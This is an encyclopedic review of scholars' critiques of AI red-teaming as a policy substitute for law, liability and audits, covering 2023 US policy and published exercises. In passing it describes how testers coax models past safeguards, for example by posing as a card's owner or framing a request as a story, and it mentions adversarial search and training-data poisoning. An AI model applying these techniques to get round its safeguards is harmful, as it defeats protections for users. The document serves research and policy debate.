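# Accountability scholars' critiques of AI red-teaming as a substitute for governance

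## How red-teaming became a policy answer in 2023, and who objected

Red-teaming means probing a system for flaws by trying to make it behave in undesired ways, often as an adversary would. Armies and computer-security teams used it for decades before AI companies did. In 2023, the United States government and the largest AI developers presented it as a main safeguard for generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other media on request.

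A number of researchers in AI ethics, auditing, law and social science objected to the role that governments and companies were giving red-teaming. Most of them thought the method useful, and several had helped to run it. They argued that it had no agreed definition, that developers controlled the testing of their own products, and that the tests covered only some of the harms AI causes. They concluded that red-teaming could not replace law, liability or public oversight, and some added that it was already displacing them.

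### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming dates from the Cold War, when the US military assigned some of its own people to play a Soviet enemy in war games, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). The writer Micah Zenko traces the idea back further, to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church created the devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood.

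Computer security borrowed the term "red team" for teams that break into an organization's systems before a real attacker does. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the fullest history in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), and stress how broad the older practice was. Besides attacking a system, a red team might build the best case against its own side's plan, or assume that the plan had already failed and work backwards to the causes. They also distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, a narrower search for weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. A red team examines people and procedures as well as technology, so it might check whether the front desk lets strangers in as well as whether the firewall holds.

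Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018 and had it look for offensive and false output as well as security holes. Other developers followed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. DeepMind used a language model to write test cases, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot and let them decide what counted as harmful.

Singh and colleagues break most red-teaming exercises into four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behavior, then study the evidence to fix the model and test later ones. The third step mostly means writing prompts. For example, a tester trying to extract a credit card number that a chatbot is supposed to keep secret might ask for it outright, be refused, then pose as the card's owner or request a story in which a character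 reads the number aloud. The researchers call this method interactive prompting because each reply informs the next attempt. If the number comes out, the tester submits the exchange, a judge decides whether it counts, and the developer can adjust the model or the filters around it.

The credit card task comes from a public exercise that Friedler, Singh and colleagues describe in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023). Other tasks were to make a model assert that some group of people is less valuable than others, and to make it claim a qualification such as a therapist's license. Anyone can check a card number, but deciding whether a paragraph ranks one group below another takes judgment, and two judges may differ.

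### Three announcements

On May 4, 2023, the White House announced that leading developers would open their models to public testing that August at DEF CON, a large computer-security convention in Las Vegas. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), the administration's fact sheet, listed Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. It described the event as a "public evaluation" and did not use the word red-teaming, but the organizers called it the Generative Red Team challenge. More than 2,200 people took part. The administration valued the event because neither the government nor the developers would do the testing. It also tied the exercise to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 statement of principles that covers discrimination and privacy as well as safety.

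On July 21, the administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, which the American National Standards Institute lists in *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of the eight commitments in the White House document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems." The companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, what models can do with tools, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. They also agreed to publish the results of adversarial testing. Most already ran such tests in-house, but the news station KTVZ reported in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* that all seven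 were now promising to let outside experts test their systems before release.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also faced no penalty for breaking their word. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" and wrote that managing AI's risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. That statement is evidence against the charge that the White House offered red-teaming in place of regulation.

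The third announcement, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), carried legal force. Biden signed it on October 30, and his successor later revoked it. Section 3 defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system ..." The flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs," unforeseen behavior and risks of misuse. The wording resembles a broader definition from 2020, when a group led by OpenAI, with academic and nonprofit partners, described red-teaming as a search for problems "in a plan, organization, or technical system," a phrase that Singh and colleagues quote. The order's definition covers only flaws in the AI system. It also treats the developer as a collaborator, whereas an older kind of red team might have examined the developer's own habits.

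Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to attach a reporting duty to this definition. The Department of Commerce had 90 days to require companies to give the federal government, on an ongoing basis, the results of red-team tests on "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies also had to describe what they had done to improve those results. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

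The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which had 270 days to write it. In the meantime companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on four subjects:

- whether a model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
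- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it can replicate itself or spread

This list omits discrimination, although the definition includes it. In May the administration had linked public testing to a charter of civil rights, but by October it wanted results about national security first.

News accounts made the duty sound broader. The day after the signing, Axios's *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* reported that certain developers would have to submit all their red-team results for government review before releasing a new model. The reporting clause does not require companies to publish the results, set a score that a model must reach, or give the government power to stop a release, so a company that reported alarming findings would still have complied.

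Red-teaming was also a smaller part of the order than its fame suggests. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had co-led the DEF CON exercise, told a House subcommittee that December that the order mentioned the practice fifteen times. The text uses the term nine times, counting "red teams." Much of the rest covers other matters, including civil rights and consumer protection. Biden called for minimum practices where federal agencies' own use of AI affects people's rights or safety. These included public consultation, checks for discrimination, and human review with remedies for people disadvantaged by an automated decision. The critics wanted similar practices for everyone, but the order applied them to the government and left private developers of the largest models with the duty to report.

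### The tools the critics had in mind

The objections rest on the idea of accountability, an arrangement in which someone must answer to others for a system's effects and faces consequences if the answer is inadequate. Red-teaming can supply facts to such an arrangement, but it does not determine who must answer or to whom.

An audit is an assessment against stated criteria, ideally by an independent party. An auditor of a hiring program might check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, which requires data on many ordinary decisions but little ingenuity. An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of how a system may affect people, done before or during its use, so it can raise the possibility that an agency should not buy the system at all.

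Liability is legal responsibility to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its customer-service chatbot, a case that Gillespie and colleagues mention. The passenger did not have to show that anyone had tested the chatbot badly.

### Who objected, and to what

The earliest organized criticism came from two nonprofits working together: the Data & Society Research Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of technology, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which helps communities recognize and manage flaws in AI. A week after DEF CON, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf asked in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (2023) what place red-teaming should have beside audits, impact assessments and incident reporting. They did not dispute that it was worth doing. Sorelle Friedler and Brian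 J. Chen joined them for the October policy brief, and a larger team spent the next year on interviews and observation. These critics knew the practice firsthand because the Alliance had helped host the DEF CON event.

A group of computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed published red-teaming exercises and asked whether they amounted to "security theater," visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. At Microsoft Research, Tarleton Gillespie, Ryland Shaw, Mary L. Gray and Jina Suh compared red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing abusive posts from social media, which platforms long kept out of public view. Microsoft had signed the July commitments. They say their essay draws on no inside information or particular empirical study, so it is informed argument more than evidence.

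Chowdhury is the hardest to place, because she promoted red-teaming but denied that developers should own it. She ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public evaluations of AI, and in her testimony, *White House Policy on AI*, she asked Congress to keep up the enthusiasm for red-teaming. She also asked for secure access to models for trusted third parties and legal protection for the people who test them, neither of which the October order had given outsiders. For high-risk uses, she proposed first checking whether an AI system does better than spending the same money on improving the existing system.

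Critics make three separate claims about red-teaming, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The mildest is that red-teaming is insufficient. Friedler and colleagues hold that it works for specific, well-defined flaws but cannot by itself deal with the harms that arise once people and institutions use a system. They call these harms sociotechnical because they come from the technology and its social setting together. Someone can accept this and still think red-teaming is the best single test available. Supporting the claim requires examples of harms that prompting cannot reveal, or proof that red-teaming results are unreliable.

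One objection is that red-teaming leaves power with developers, who choose which harms to look for, who looks for them, and how much the public learns. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but by its own account, quoted by Gillespie and colleagues, it started with its own hypothesis about where the highest risks lay and adjusted from there. Contracts, access rules and publication records can confirm or refute this objection, but better test methods would not answer it.

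The boldest of the three claims is displacement, the idea that attention to red-teaming made other forms of governance less likely. The day after Biden signed the order, Chen told Axios that red-teaming as a policy solution was "side-lining other necessary AI accountability mechanisms." In the same article, his colleague Ranjit Singh suggested this might happen because methods for making AI accountable compete for scarce money, and red-teaming has the advantage of being well established and easy for companies to focus on. This is plausible, but in October 2023 it was as much a prediction as an observation. Neither man pointed to a law or an audit program that had failed because red-teaming took its place, and there had hardly been time for one to fail so soon after the announcements.

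## The argument that testing cannot replace law

Critics based their argument that red-teaming is insufficient on what such a test can do, so it did not depend on later events. A red team finds flaws that it can provoke by interacting with a system, and some harms are not flaws of that kind. Even when a red team finds a flaw, the discovery does not oblige anyone to fix it or to compensate the people it has already hurt. Preventing or remedying these harms therefore requires more than testing, and the critics thought it had to include law.

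### When red-teaming works and when it fails

Friedler and colleagues gave the fullest version of this reasoning in their October 2023 policy brief. They named four conditions under which red-teaming works and four under which it does not, then made four recommendations. The lists match almost line for line:

| Red-teaming works when | It does not work when | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Testers look for well-defined flaws, so everyone can agree that they have found one | The outcome is complex or people dispute it, as with "fairness" | Say openly what an exercise can and cannot assess |
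| Outside groups have full access to the system, and the public learns what testers found | The developer keeps the process and the system closed | Give outsiders access and disclose the results |
| It forms part of a broader assessment | Someone treats it as a seal of approval | Combine it with algorithmic impact assessments, external audits and public consultation |
| Those responsible have committed plans and resources to fix what testers find, with redress for people harmed by a system already in use | Nobody has committed the plans or resources | Put staff, money and decision-making in place before the exercise starts |

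Companies that fail to let outsiders into red-teaming, publish the findings or set money aside for repairs could start doing so without changing the method. The limits concerning disputed outcomes and seals of approval are more fundamental, and most of the argument for law depends on them.

If testers report that a system is unfair, the developer can reply that it is fair under another definition. Further prompting cannot settle which definition to use, so someone has to choose. Legislatures and courts make such choices in public, and people disadvantaged by them can challenge them. In a red-team exercise, the developer or the organizer usually chooses. A red team could, however, use a definition that lawmakers have supplied.

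Seals of approval are hard to justify through testing because tests cover only some of the ways a system can behave. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) explain this problem in *Security practices in AI development* by comparison with ordinary software. A program with sixty independent yes-or-no branches can run in more than a billion billion ways, and each additional branch doubles the number. Engineers therefore test a sample and predict the rest, and their predictions are only as good as their assumptions about where the errors are. The problem is worse for people testing a chatbot, because it accepts any text.

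That reasoning counts against every kind of test, including audits, and governments rely on incomplete tests in other fields. Ranjit Singh, who co-wrote the policy brief, drew a comparison with drug regulation in an interview for Siegel Family Endowment, *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming*. A drug company does its own testing, and the US Food and Drug Administration then judges whether the company tested properly and whether the drug is safe to sell. Incomplete tests can serve as evidence there because a public authority decides what follows from them. No American agency had that role for chatbots in 2023.

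In comments to NIST, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society argued that red-teaming is inadequate for weapons and cyberattacks as well as for sociotechnical harms such as discrimination (CDT, 2024). They argued that even biological weapons and hacking are impossible to understand without considering who attempts them and why. A chatbot's correct answer about growing a pathogen is more dangerous in the hands of someone who has a laboratory and the skill to use it, so a red team that records the answer needs other evidence to estimate the danger.

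### What the Blueprint promised besides safety

Two months before the policy brief, Singh and colleagues had made a shorter argument from the administration's own documents. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights has five principles. Red-teaming, they wrote, contributes to the obligation to build safe and effective systems and cannot satisfy the other four:

- protection from algorithmic discrimination
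- data privacy
- notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of its decisions
- human alternatives for people who want to opt out or whom the system has failed

The White House viewed red-teaming more favorably. The DEF CON organizers had sorted their challenges under the Blueprint's principles. After the event, Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, called outside red-teaming effective at detecting bias, discrimination and privacy risks, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Official Says External Red-Team Assessments of LLMs Could Improve AI*.

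Both sides can be right, because a test can find violations of a principle without showing that the principle has been satisfied. A tester who extracts a credit card number has found a privacy flaw, but privacy also depends on how much data a company collects and with whose permission, which no prompt controls. A red team is even less able to examine notice and human alternatives, because those duties fall on the employer, bank or hospital that uses the model. For example, an employer could run a thoroughly tested model and never tell applicants that it had screened them.

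Singh and colleagues also raised questions that come before any test. They wrote that red-teaming "is not a plan" and only improves existing plans. A red team that probes a welfare agency's chatbot, for example, takes the agency's decision to buy it as given. They wanted the public to have a say in whether a technology is needed or desirable. They added that red-teaming would not protect workers' jobs or their right to organize. This objection is the hardest to answer, because a system can threaten someone's job by working exactly as its developer intended.

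### A hiring tool that no single prompt exposes

In an invented example, an employer uses an AI tool to decide which applicants get an interview. Two hundred people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The tool passes 100 people from group A (50%) and 60 from group B (30%), so group B's pass rate is 0.6 times group A's. Under a US federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to pass 80 people from group B.

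Suppose a red team had tested the tool before the employer bought it. When the testers asked it to rank the two groups, it refused. When they submitted the same résumé under names typical of each group, both versions got the same score. But the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, and more people in group B have gaps because more of them have left work to care for relatives. Each rejection looks defensible by itself, and the disparity appears only in the totals, so finding it requires records of many applicants' results and the group each belonged to. If only ten people from each group had applied, the same rates would have meant five passes against three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

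Testers could feed the tool thousands of résumés and compare the rates, as a defender of red-teaming might suggest, but that would be an audit, and they would need résumés that resembled those of the real applicants. The name matters little until a law or a contract requires "red-teaming" and nothing else. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) documents at length that the term has no settled meaning. Singh said in the Siegel Family Endowment interview that companies "can simply say that they did red-teaming."

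Even if an auditor finds the ratio of 0.6, a rejected applicant is not told that a tool screened the application and has no remedy for the lost interview. American discrimination law provides part of what is missing. Chowdhury reminded Congress in December 2023 that the Supreme Court had dealt with a similar problem in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, when employers were using aptitude tests that unintentionally discriminated. The Court ruled that a test's effects matter regardless of the employer's intent.

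She also cited three questions that the Justice Department asks about discrimination under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. Does the harm fall disproportionately on one group? Is there a substantial, legitimate justification? Would an alternative achieve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect? The ratio of 0.6 is relevant to the first question. Answering the other two requires evidence about what the employer needs and someone with the authority to decide.

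The four-fifths rule may not last. It comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978, and in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis, which expected the removal to have only a limited effect on private employers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for final action.

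If the commission withdraws the guidelines, the hypothetical tool's ratio will still be 0.6, but an applicant will find it harder to use that ratio against the employer. This supports the critics' view that a measurement has consequences only if a rule imposes them. It also weakens any suggestion that law is more dependable than testing, since a government can withdraw a rule as easily as a company can drop a test.

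### Which critics asked for liability

Liability would give the rejected applicant the most direct remedy, because someone would have to pay compensation, but few of the critics asked for it by name. Singh and colleagues wanted laws, regulations and enforcement. Friedler and colleagues called for "pathways to redress," enforceable protection of people's rights and government regulation. Redress might include compensation, but it could equally mean a complaints office or a person who reconsiders the decision.

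Gillespie and colleagues mention liability mainly as a worry for companies. A small developer that cannot afford its own red team, for example, may hire a specialist firm partly to calm its fears of being sued. When Chowdhury (2023) testified to the House Science Committee in the summer before DEF CON, she treated liability as a danger to testers rather than a remedy for people harmed by AI. She feared that companies would sue independent researchers who probed their systems, and she asked Congress to reduce that risk.

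Singh came closest to the remedy in the Siegel Family Endowment interview. He said that he and his colleagues had argued for courts as a counterbalance to regulators, because an agency can grow too sympathetic to the companies it oversees. Someone harmed as a result could then take the case to court. He added that judges reject many such claims because the harm has not happened yet. For example, a person whose data an AI system has exposed may be able to show only a risk of identity fraud. Singh did not propose a liability rule for AI developers.

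### The comparison with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues begin with the people who do the testing. They compare red-teaming with content moderation and warn that AI companies are repeating the mistakes of social media platforms. Their essay is not an empirical study, so the comparison is best read as a set of hypotheses with good support from history.

One of the platforms' mistakes was to make value judgments in private. They had to decide what counted as harassment or hate speech, and early moderators followed the rule of thumb "Feel bad? Take it down." The platforms relied on their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies now draw up very similar lists of forbidden content, but rarely explain how they choose what to include or why their own staff should decide.

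Red-teaming can also hide the labor behind it. A company's own red-teamers usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from speaking publicly. Outside experts often receive access credits or prestige instead of money. Companies also send some of the work to data vendors, often overseas, where it is harder to trace and workers have more difficulty asserting labor protections. Each additional intermediary makes it harder for outsiders to learn who judged a model safe.

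Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and some have sued their employers. Red-teamers see similar material and must also invent it. A tester may spend a day thinking like a harasser or a trafficker to write convincing prompts, and one told a newspaper that "the more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Gillespie and colleagues fear that this produces "moral injury," the distress of acting against one's own values. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied the psychological effects of red-teaming, though they cite one study that found similar strains among red-teamers, moderators and data labelers. They think automating the work may not solve the problem, because companies could then spend less on the well-being of the testers who remain.

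These concerns do not bear equally on the three claims about red-teaming. The concern about private value judgments is about developer control, and publishing the lists of harms would partly answer it. Harm to workers is a separate concern, because a company could test its model very well, publish everything and still injure its testers. The remedy would lie more in employment law than in AI policy.

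The comparison with social media is weakest on responsibility. Platforms moderate what their users post, and the US law Section 230 largely protects them from liability for it. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. Singh made this point in the Siegel Family Endowment interview, adding that it can be hard to tell whether a user provoked a bad answer or the model was prone to it anyway. This difference in who produces the content makes the case for holding AI companies legally responsible stronger than the same case was against social media companies.

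### How testing might crowd out law

Everything so far is compatible with red-teaming and law both growing. The claim that red-teaming displaces law requires several more things to be true. Politicians and regulators must have so little attention to spare that time spent on red-teaming takes time away from other measures. They, or the voters behind them, must give companies credit for testing and be reassured enough to ask for less law than they otherwise would. There must also have been some law, such as a bill in Congress, that would have passed without red-teaming.

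Spelda and Stritecky offer the most developed account of how the reassurance might work. They take the idea of "securitization" from scholars who study how authorities manage fears about terrorism and migration. On this theory, people who run risk-management routines gain the standing to tell everyone else what is safe.

Companies train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, then use red-teaming to look for the gaps that training left. Neither step can guarantee safety, although governments and the public want guarantees. Companies therefore publicize this routine of training and testing, admit that their methods fall short and announce research to improve them. People come to equate AI safety with the routine, and governments write it into policy. Spelda and Stritecky cite Biden's October 2023 executive order as an example.

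They collected no new data, and events would have unfolded in much the same way if officials had simply judged red-teaming useful. They raise that possibility themselves, asking whether the order came from a successful partnership between government and industry. They choose the more suspicious reading "from a critical perspective," which is a choice of theory, not a finding. Distinguishing the two readings would require records of what officials considered and dropped.

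They propose using small models for specific tasks, which would narrow the gap that companies now fill with announcements. Such models have fewer behaviors to test, and an existing agency could oversee them. One of their examples is a LinkedIn model that matches candidates with jobs. A labor regulator might well supervise such a model better than a new AI office could, but the regulator would still need the hiring records, because a narrow tool can produce a ratio of 0.6 as easily as a general one.

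Better evidence that voluntary measures reduce demand for regulation comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programs by companies to protect the environment made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The White House commitments of July 2023 came close to that condition because most of the leading American AI developers joined at once. However, the experiments were about the environment, and they measured what people wanted, which can differ from what a legislature does.

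Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of a company, activists who can boycott it, and a regulator. Without a regulator, the option to self-regulate hurts the company, because activists will keep up a boycott to force it to do so. With a regulator, the option benefits the company, because it can restrain itself a little and head off a stricter rule. The model complicates the displacement story because, if companies restrain themselves to preempt regulation, the July commitments were partly a response to a real threat of law, and the absence of a law after testing doesn't show how serious that threat was.

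*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that voluntary measures that displace public rules can sometimes leave society better off because they cost less to run. This depends on the companies making a genuine effort, and the gain may be smaller than government regulation would bring. The critics' objections to red-teaming apply here, because a voluntary test that covers only a few of the harms a law would cover is a poor substitute for that law.

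The evidence on limited attention runs against the displacement argument, although it comes from a related question. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms or benefits. Warnings of catastrophe raised fears of catastrophe without reducing concern about bias or lost jobs. But the displacement argument depends on the attention of congressional committees, not the public, and a committee with few hearing dates left may be unable to act on both kinds of risk.

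Voters do not seem to have concluded that companies can govern themselves. *Governing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a survey in which researchers showed people in seven countries hypothetical regulations with varying features and asked which they preferred. On average, people favored government over private authority, though Brazilians leaned slightly toward self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Trust in technology companies had no significant link with support for regulation. If reassuring voters reduced their demand for regulation, one would expect people who trusted the companies to want less of it. The researchers did not test how people respond when they hear that a company has red-teamed its product.

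Some accusations of delay had other targets. Kak and Myers West, the co-executive directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for stronger rules on AI companies, called the Senate's nine closed "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic." They said the forums had diverted the momentum for regulation into a process that industry dominated. They wanted enforceable law and a duty on companies to show that products are safe before release. Their complaint has the same logic as the displacement argument, but it was about the forums and mentioned neither red-teaming nor liability.

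### Replies from supporters of red-teaming

Chowdhury accepted much of the criticism. In her House Science testimony, she called red-teaming under company control "necessary but insufficient" and proposed opening it to the public. She argued that independent testers could establish what AI systems do to people, whereas closed systems leave outsiders with only anecdotes. She also saw public events as a way to train independent auditors. New York City and the European Union had begun to require independent audits, but few people knew how to do them, and technology companies hired many of those who did.

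This is a good reply to the displacement argument, because it makes red-teaming a source of the skilled people regulators would need. Chowdhury also asked for a new federal body on responsible technology and a global one with some enforcement power, so she was not offering public testing as a substitute for government.

Public participation can answer the complaint about developer control, but how well it does so depends on what participants are allowed to decide. *Experimental Publics*, a study of public red-teaming based partly on 28 interviews, distinguishes two kinds of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system, for instance by supplying examples of bad answers. Deliberative feedback uses those examples in a public debate about priorities and how to hold powerful companies to account.

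Supporters of public red-teaming have often described an instrumental form of it. *Reality Check* (2025), which Chowdhury co-wrote, presents public testers, who widen the range of risks tested, as a complement to experts. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, extended access further with a pilot open to any adult living in the United States. Opening testing to the public brings in new knowledge about harm but does not by itself let the public set the agenda. Gillespie and colleagues point out that acting on what volunteers find still depends on the companies' goodwill.

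In *Red Teaming AI*, Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) argue that the results of red-teaming depend on who sets the targets, who sits on the red team and who decides what counts as success. A system can look free of discrimination because nobody told the testers to look for it. Engineers from a rival company would find different problems in a health care chatbot than advocates for neglected patients would. And if a model produces instructions for a biological weapon, someone has to establish whether they would work.

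They recommend that testers publish these choices and the reasons for them, that the public have a say in some of the choices, and that an independent body oversee the process. Without such changes, they warn, red-teaming could become a "rubber stamp" that lets companies certify their own products. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity (2026)* similarly objects that officials and executives negotiated the July 2023 commitments without public deliberation or a vote in Congress, and that the companies define safety, check their own compliance and interpret the results.

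Better details would meet several of Friedler and colleagues' conditions, including those on access and clear definitions, but would not give the rejected applicant a remedy. The proposal also needs someone to make companies accept an independent overseer, because a company that dislikes the overseer can leave a voluntary scheme. Fazelpour and his co-authors therefore come close to the critics they might seem to be answering, treating red-teaming as one duty within a system of rules.

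The administration's defenders could point to the 2023 order's sections on civil rights and consumer protection. Those sections are hard to reconcile with Spelda and Stritecky's statement that the order accepted red-teaming and training on human preferences as enough for AI safety. The White House would have had little reason to write them if it had believed those methods were enough.

The reply is stronger against the charge that officials forgot about civil rights than against the charge that they relied too much on testing when dealing with private developers. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies. Only Congress could have given job applicants a new federal right to sue the companies that screen them, so the order's civil-rights sections do not show whether the attention to red-teaming made Congress less likely to do so.

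## What reviews of published exercises and papers found

The October 2023 order required developers to report the results of their red-teaming but did not specify what a red team had to do. In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether the practice was concrete enough to build regulation on or was, in their phrase, "the stuff of vibes." They examined public accounts of six exercises, classified 104 research papers, and analyzed the comments that companies, campaigners and members of the public had sent to NIST about the guidelines it was writing. Their study is the main documentary evidence that red-teaming was ill-defined.

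### Six exercises and three kinds of team

The six exercises were Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4, DeepMind's test of its language model Gopher, Anthropic's tests of Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public event at DEF CON. The researchers found them by searching for reports and news stories, and relied mostly on what the organizers had published about their own work. For four of the six, one source was a 2023 paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. In it, the Forum conceded "a lack of clarity" about how to define AI red-teaming.

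The exercises were all called red-teaming but differed in almost every other respect. Anthropic examined Claude 2 for risks to national security, but broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behavior, were more common. Some organizations ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. In part of its early work, Microsoft experimented with the underlying model to see what it could do, without testing for a particular attack.

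The organizers used three kinds of team:

- experts chosen for their knowledge of a field such as national security, health care or law, some of them employees and some outsiders
- crowds, recruited through a website for paid piecework or at a live event
- language models that the developer had prompted or trained to attack a model

Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and people at the live event could do only one task. With so little time, some testers kept returning to whatever produced harmful answers quickly, so harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested. If 2,200 people each spend 50 minutes testing, they put in more than 1,800 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one person, but none of them has time to develop a difficult attack.

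Experts worked under fewer limits than crowdworkers. OpenAI and Anthropic reported six to seven months of red-teaming before they released GPT-4 and Claude 2, and some experts received versions of a model without its safety guardrails. However, the six to seven months cover a whole program, so they aren't directly comparable to the 30 to 50 minutes one crowdworker spent on one task. An individual expert might have worked on the program for a few days or throughout.

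Developers who use language models as testers are limited mainly by computing power and the number of prompts. They also need a program to judge which replies are offensive, and it recognizes only the kinds of offensive language in its training examples, so a very large automated search can miss a whole category of harm.

In three of the six cases, the organizers published examples of the harmful behavior they had found. Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers, while OpenAI and DeepMind gave selected examples. In the other three, the organizers withheld specifics, usually because they considered them too sensitive. Developers tended to disclose what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts or computing, and none gave a complete cost. Feffer and colleagues argue that cost figures would be of little use to an attacker. A university or nonprofit could,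 however, use them to judge whether it could afford to run such an exercise.

Every exercise revealed problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The developers instead proposed or adopted fixes, often describing them too vaguely for a reader to tell whether they had worked. The researchers point to a conflict of interest, since an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release. Outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block one.

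The absence of blocked releases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the study, noted when presenting its findings at a February 2024 workshop that some of the exercises tested models that were already public, so there was no release to block (Carnegie Mellon University, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). A developer that shelved a model after alarming results would also have had little reason to publish an account for researchers to find.

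The study also found evidence in favor of red-teaming. The developers had already evaluated all of these models in other ways, such as by scoring their output for toxicity or asking people to rate their answers. In every case, red-teaming revealed harmful behavior that the more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

Six cases, found because they were public, cannot represent the industry, and the researchers do not claim they do. They also acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. A seventh report would have moved the share of organizers publishing examples from half to either 43% or 57%. But six cases are enough to establish that companies were using "red-teaming" to describe very different activities, which is the finding that matters most for the critics' argument.

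### Disputed and undisputed harms in 104 papers

In their review of the research literature, Feffer and colleagues coined two terms. A dissentive risk is one whose definition or seriousness people dispute. Their examples include hate speech, which has many definitions, and bloody images, which may be acceptable in some settings but not others. A consentive risk is one where people agree that the output is dangerous and unacceptable whatever the context, such as leaking private information or training data, writing insecure code, or composing phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords.

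The terms do not divide social harms from physical ones. The researchers class a request for bomb-making instructions as dissentive because the information is on Wikipedia and some people would accept an answer in some contexts. They also class a request for a plan to destroy humanity as dissentive.

The review also sorted the papers by method. In some studies, people wrote the prompts and judged the replies by hand, and in others AI helped with one or both jobs. Other studies used algorithmic search, in which a program keeps altering a prompt until the model fails, or targeted attacks, which exploit a particular weakness, such as a language in which the model has had little safety training.

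| Type of risk | By hand | By hand with AI | Algorithmic search | Targeted attack | All methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 | 69 |
| Consentive | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Both | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All papers | 20 | 42 | 14 | 28 | 104 |

About two thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks, and fewer than a fifth dealt only with consentive ones. Fourteen covered both, so a single study might test for hate speech and leaked personal details. The remaining two covered neither and introduced methods for testers who have not yet decided what counts as harmful.

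Researchers also made different assumptions about the attacker. Some assumed the attacker could only type prompts. Others assumed the attacker had enough computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat a model's safeguards, or could add harmful examples to its training data. A developer could truthfully report that its model withstood red-teaming by the first kind of attacker without knowing how it would perform against the others.

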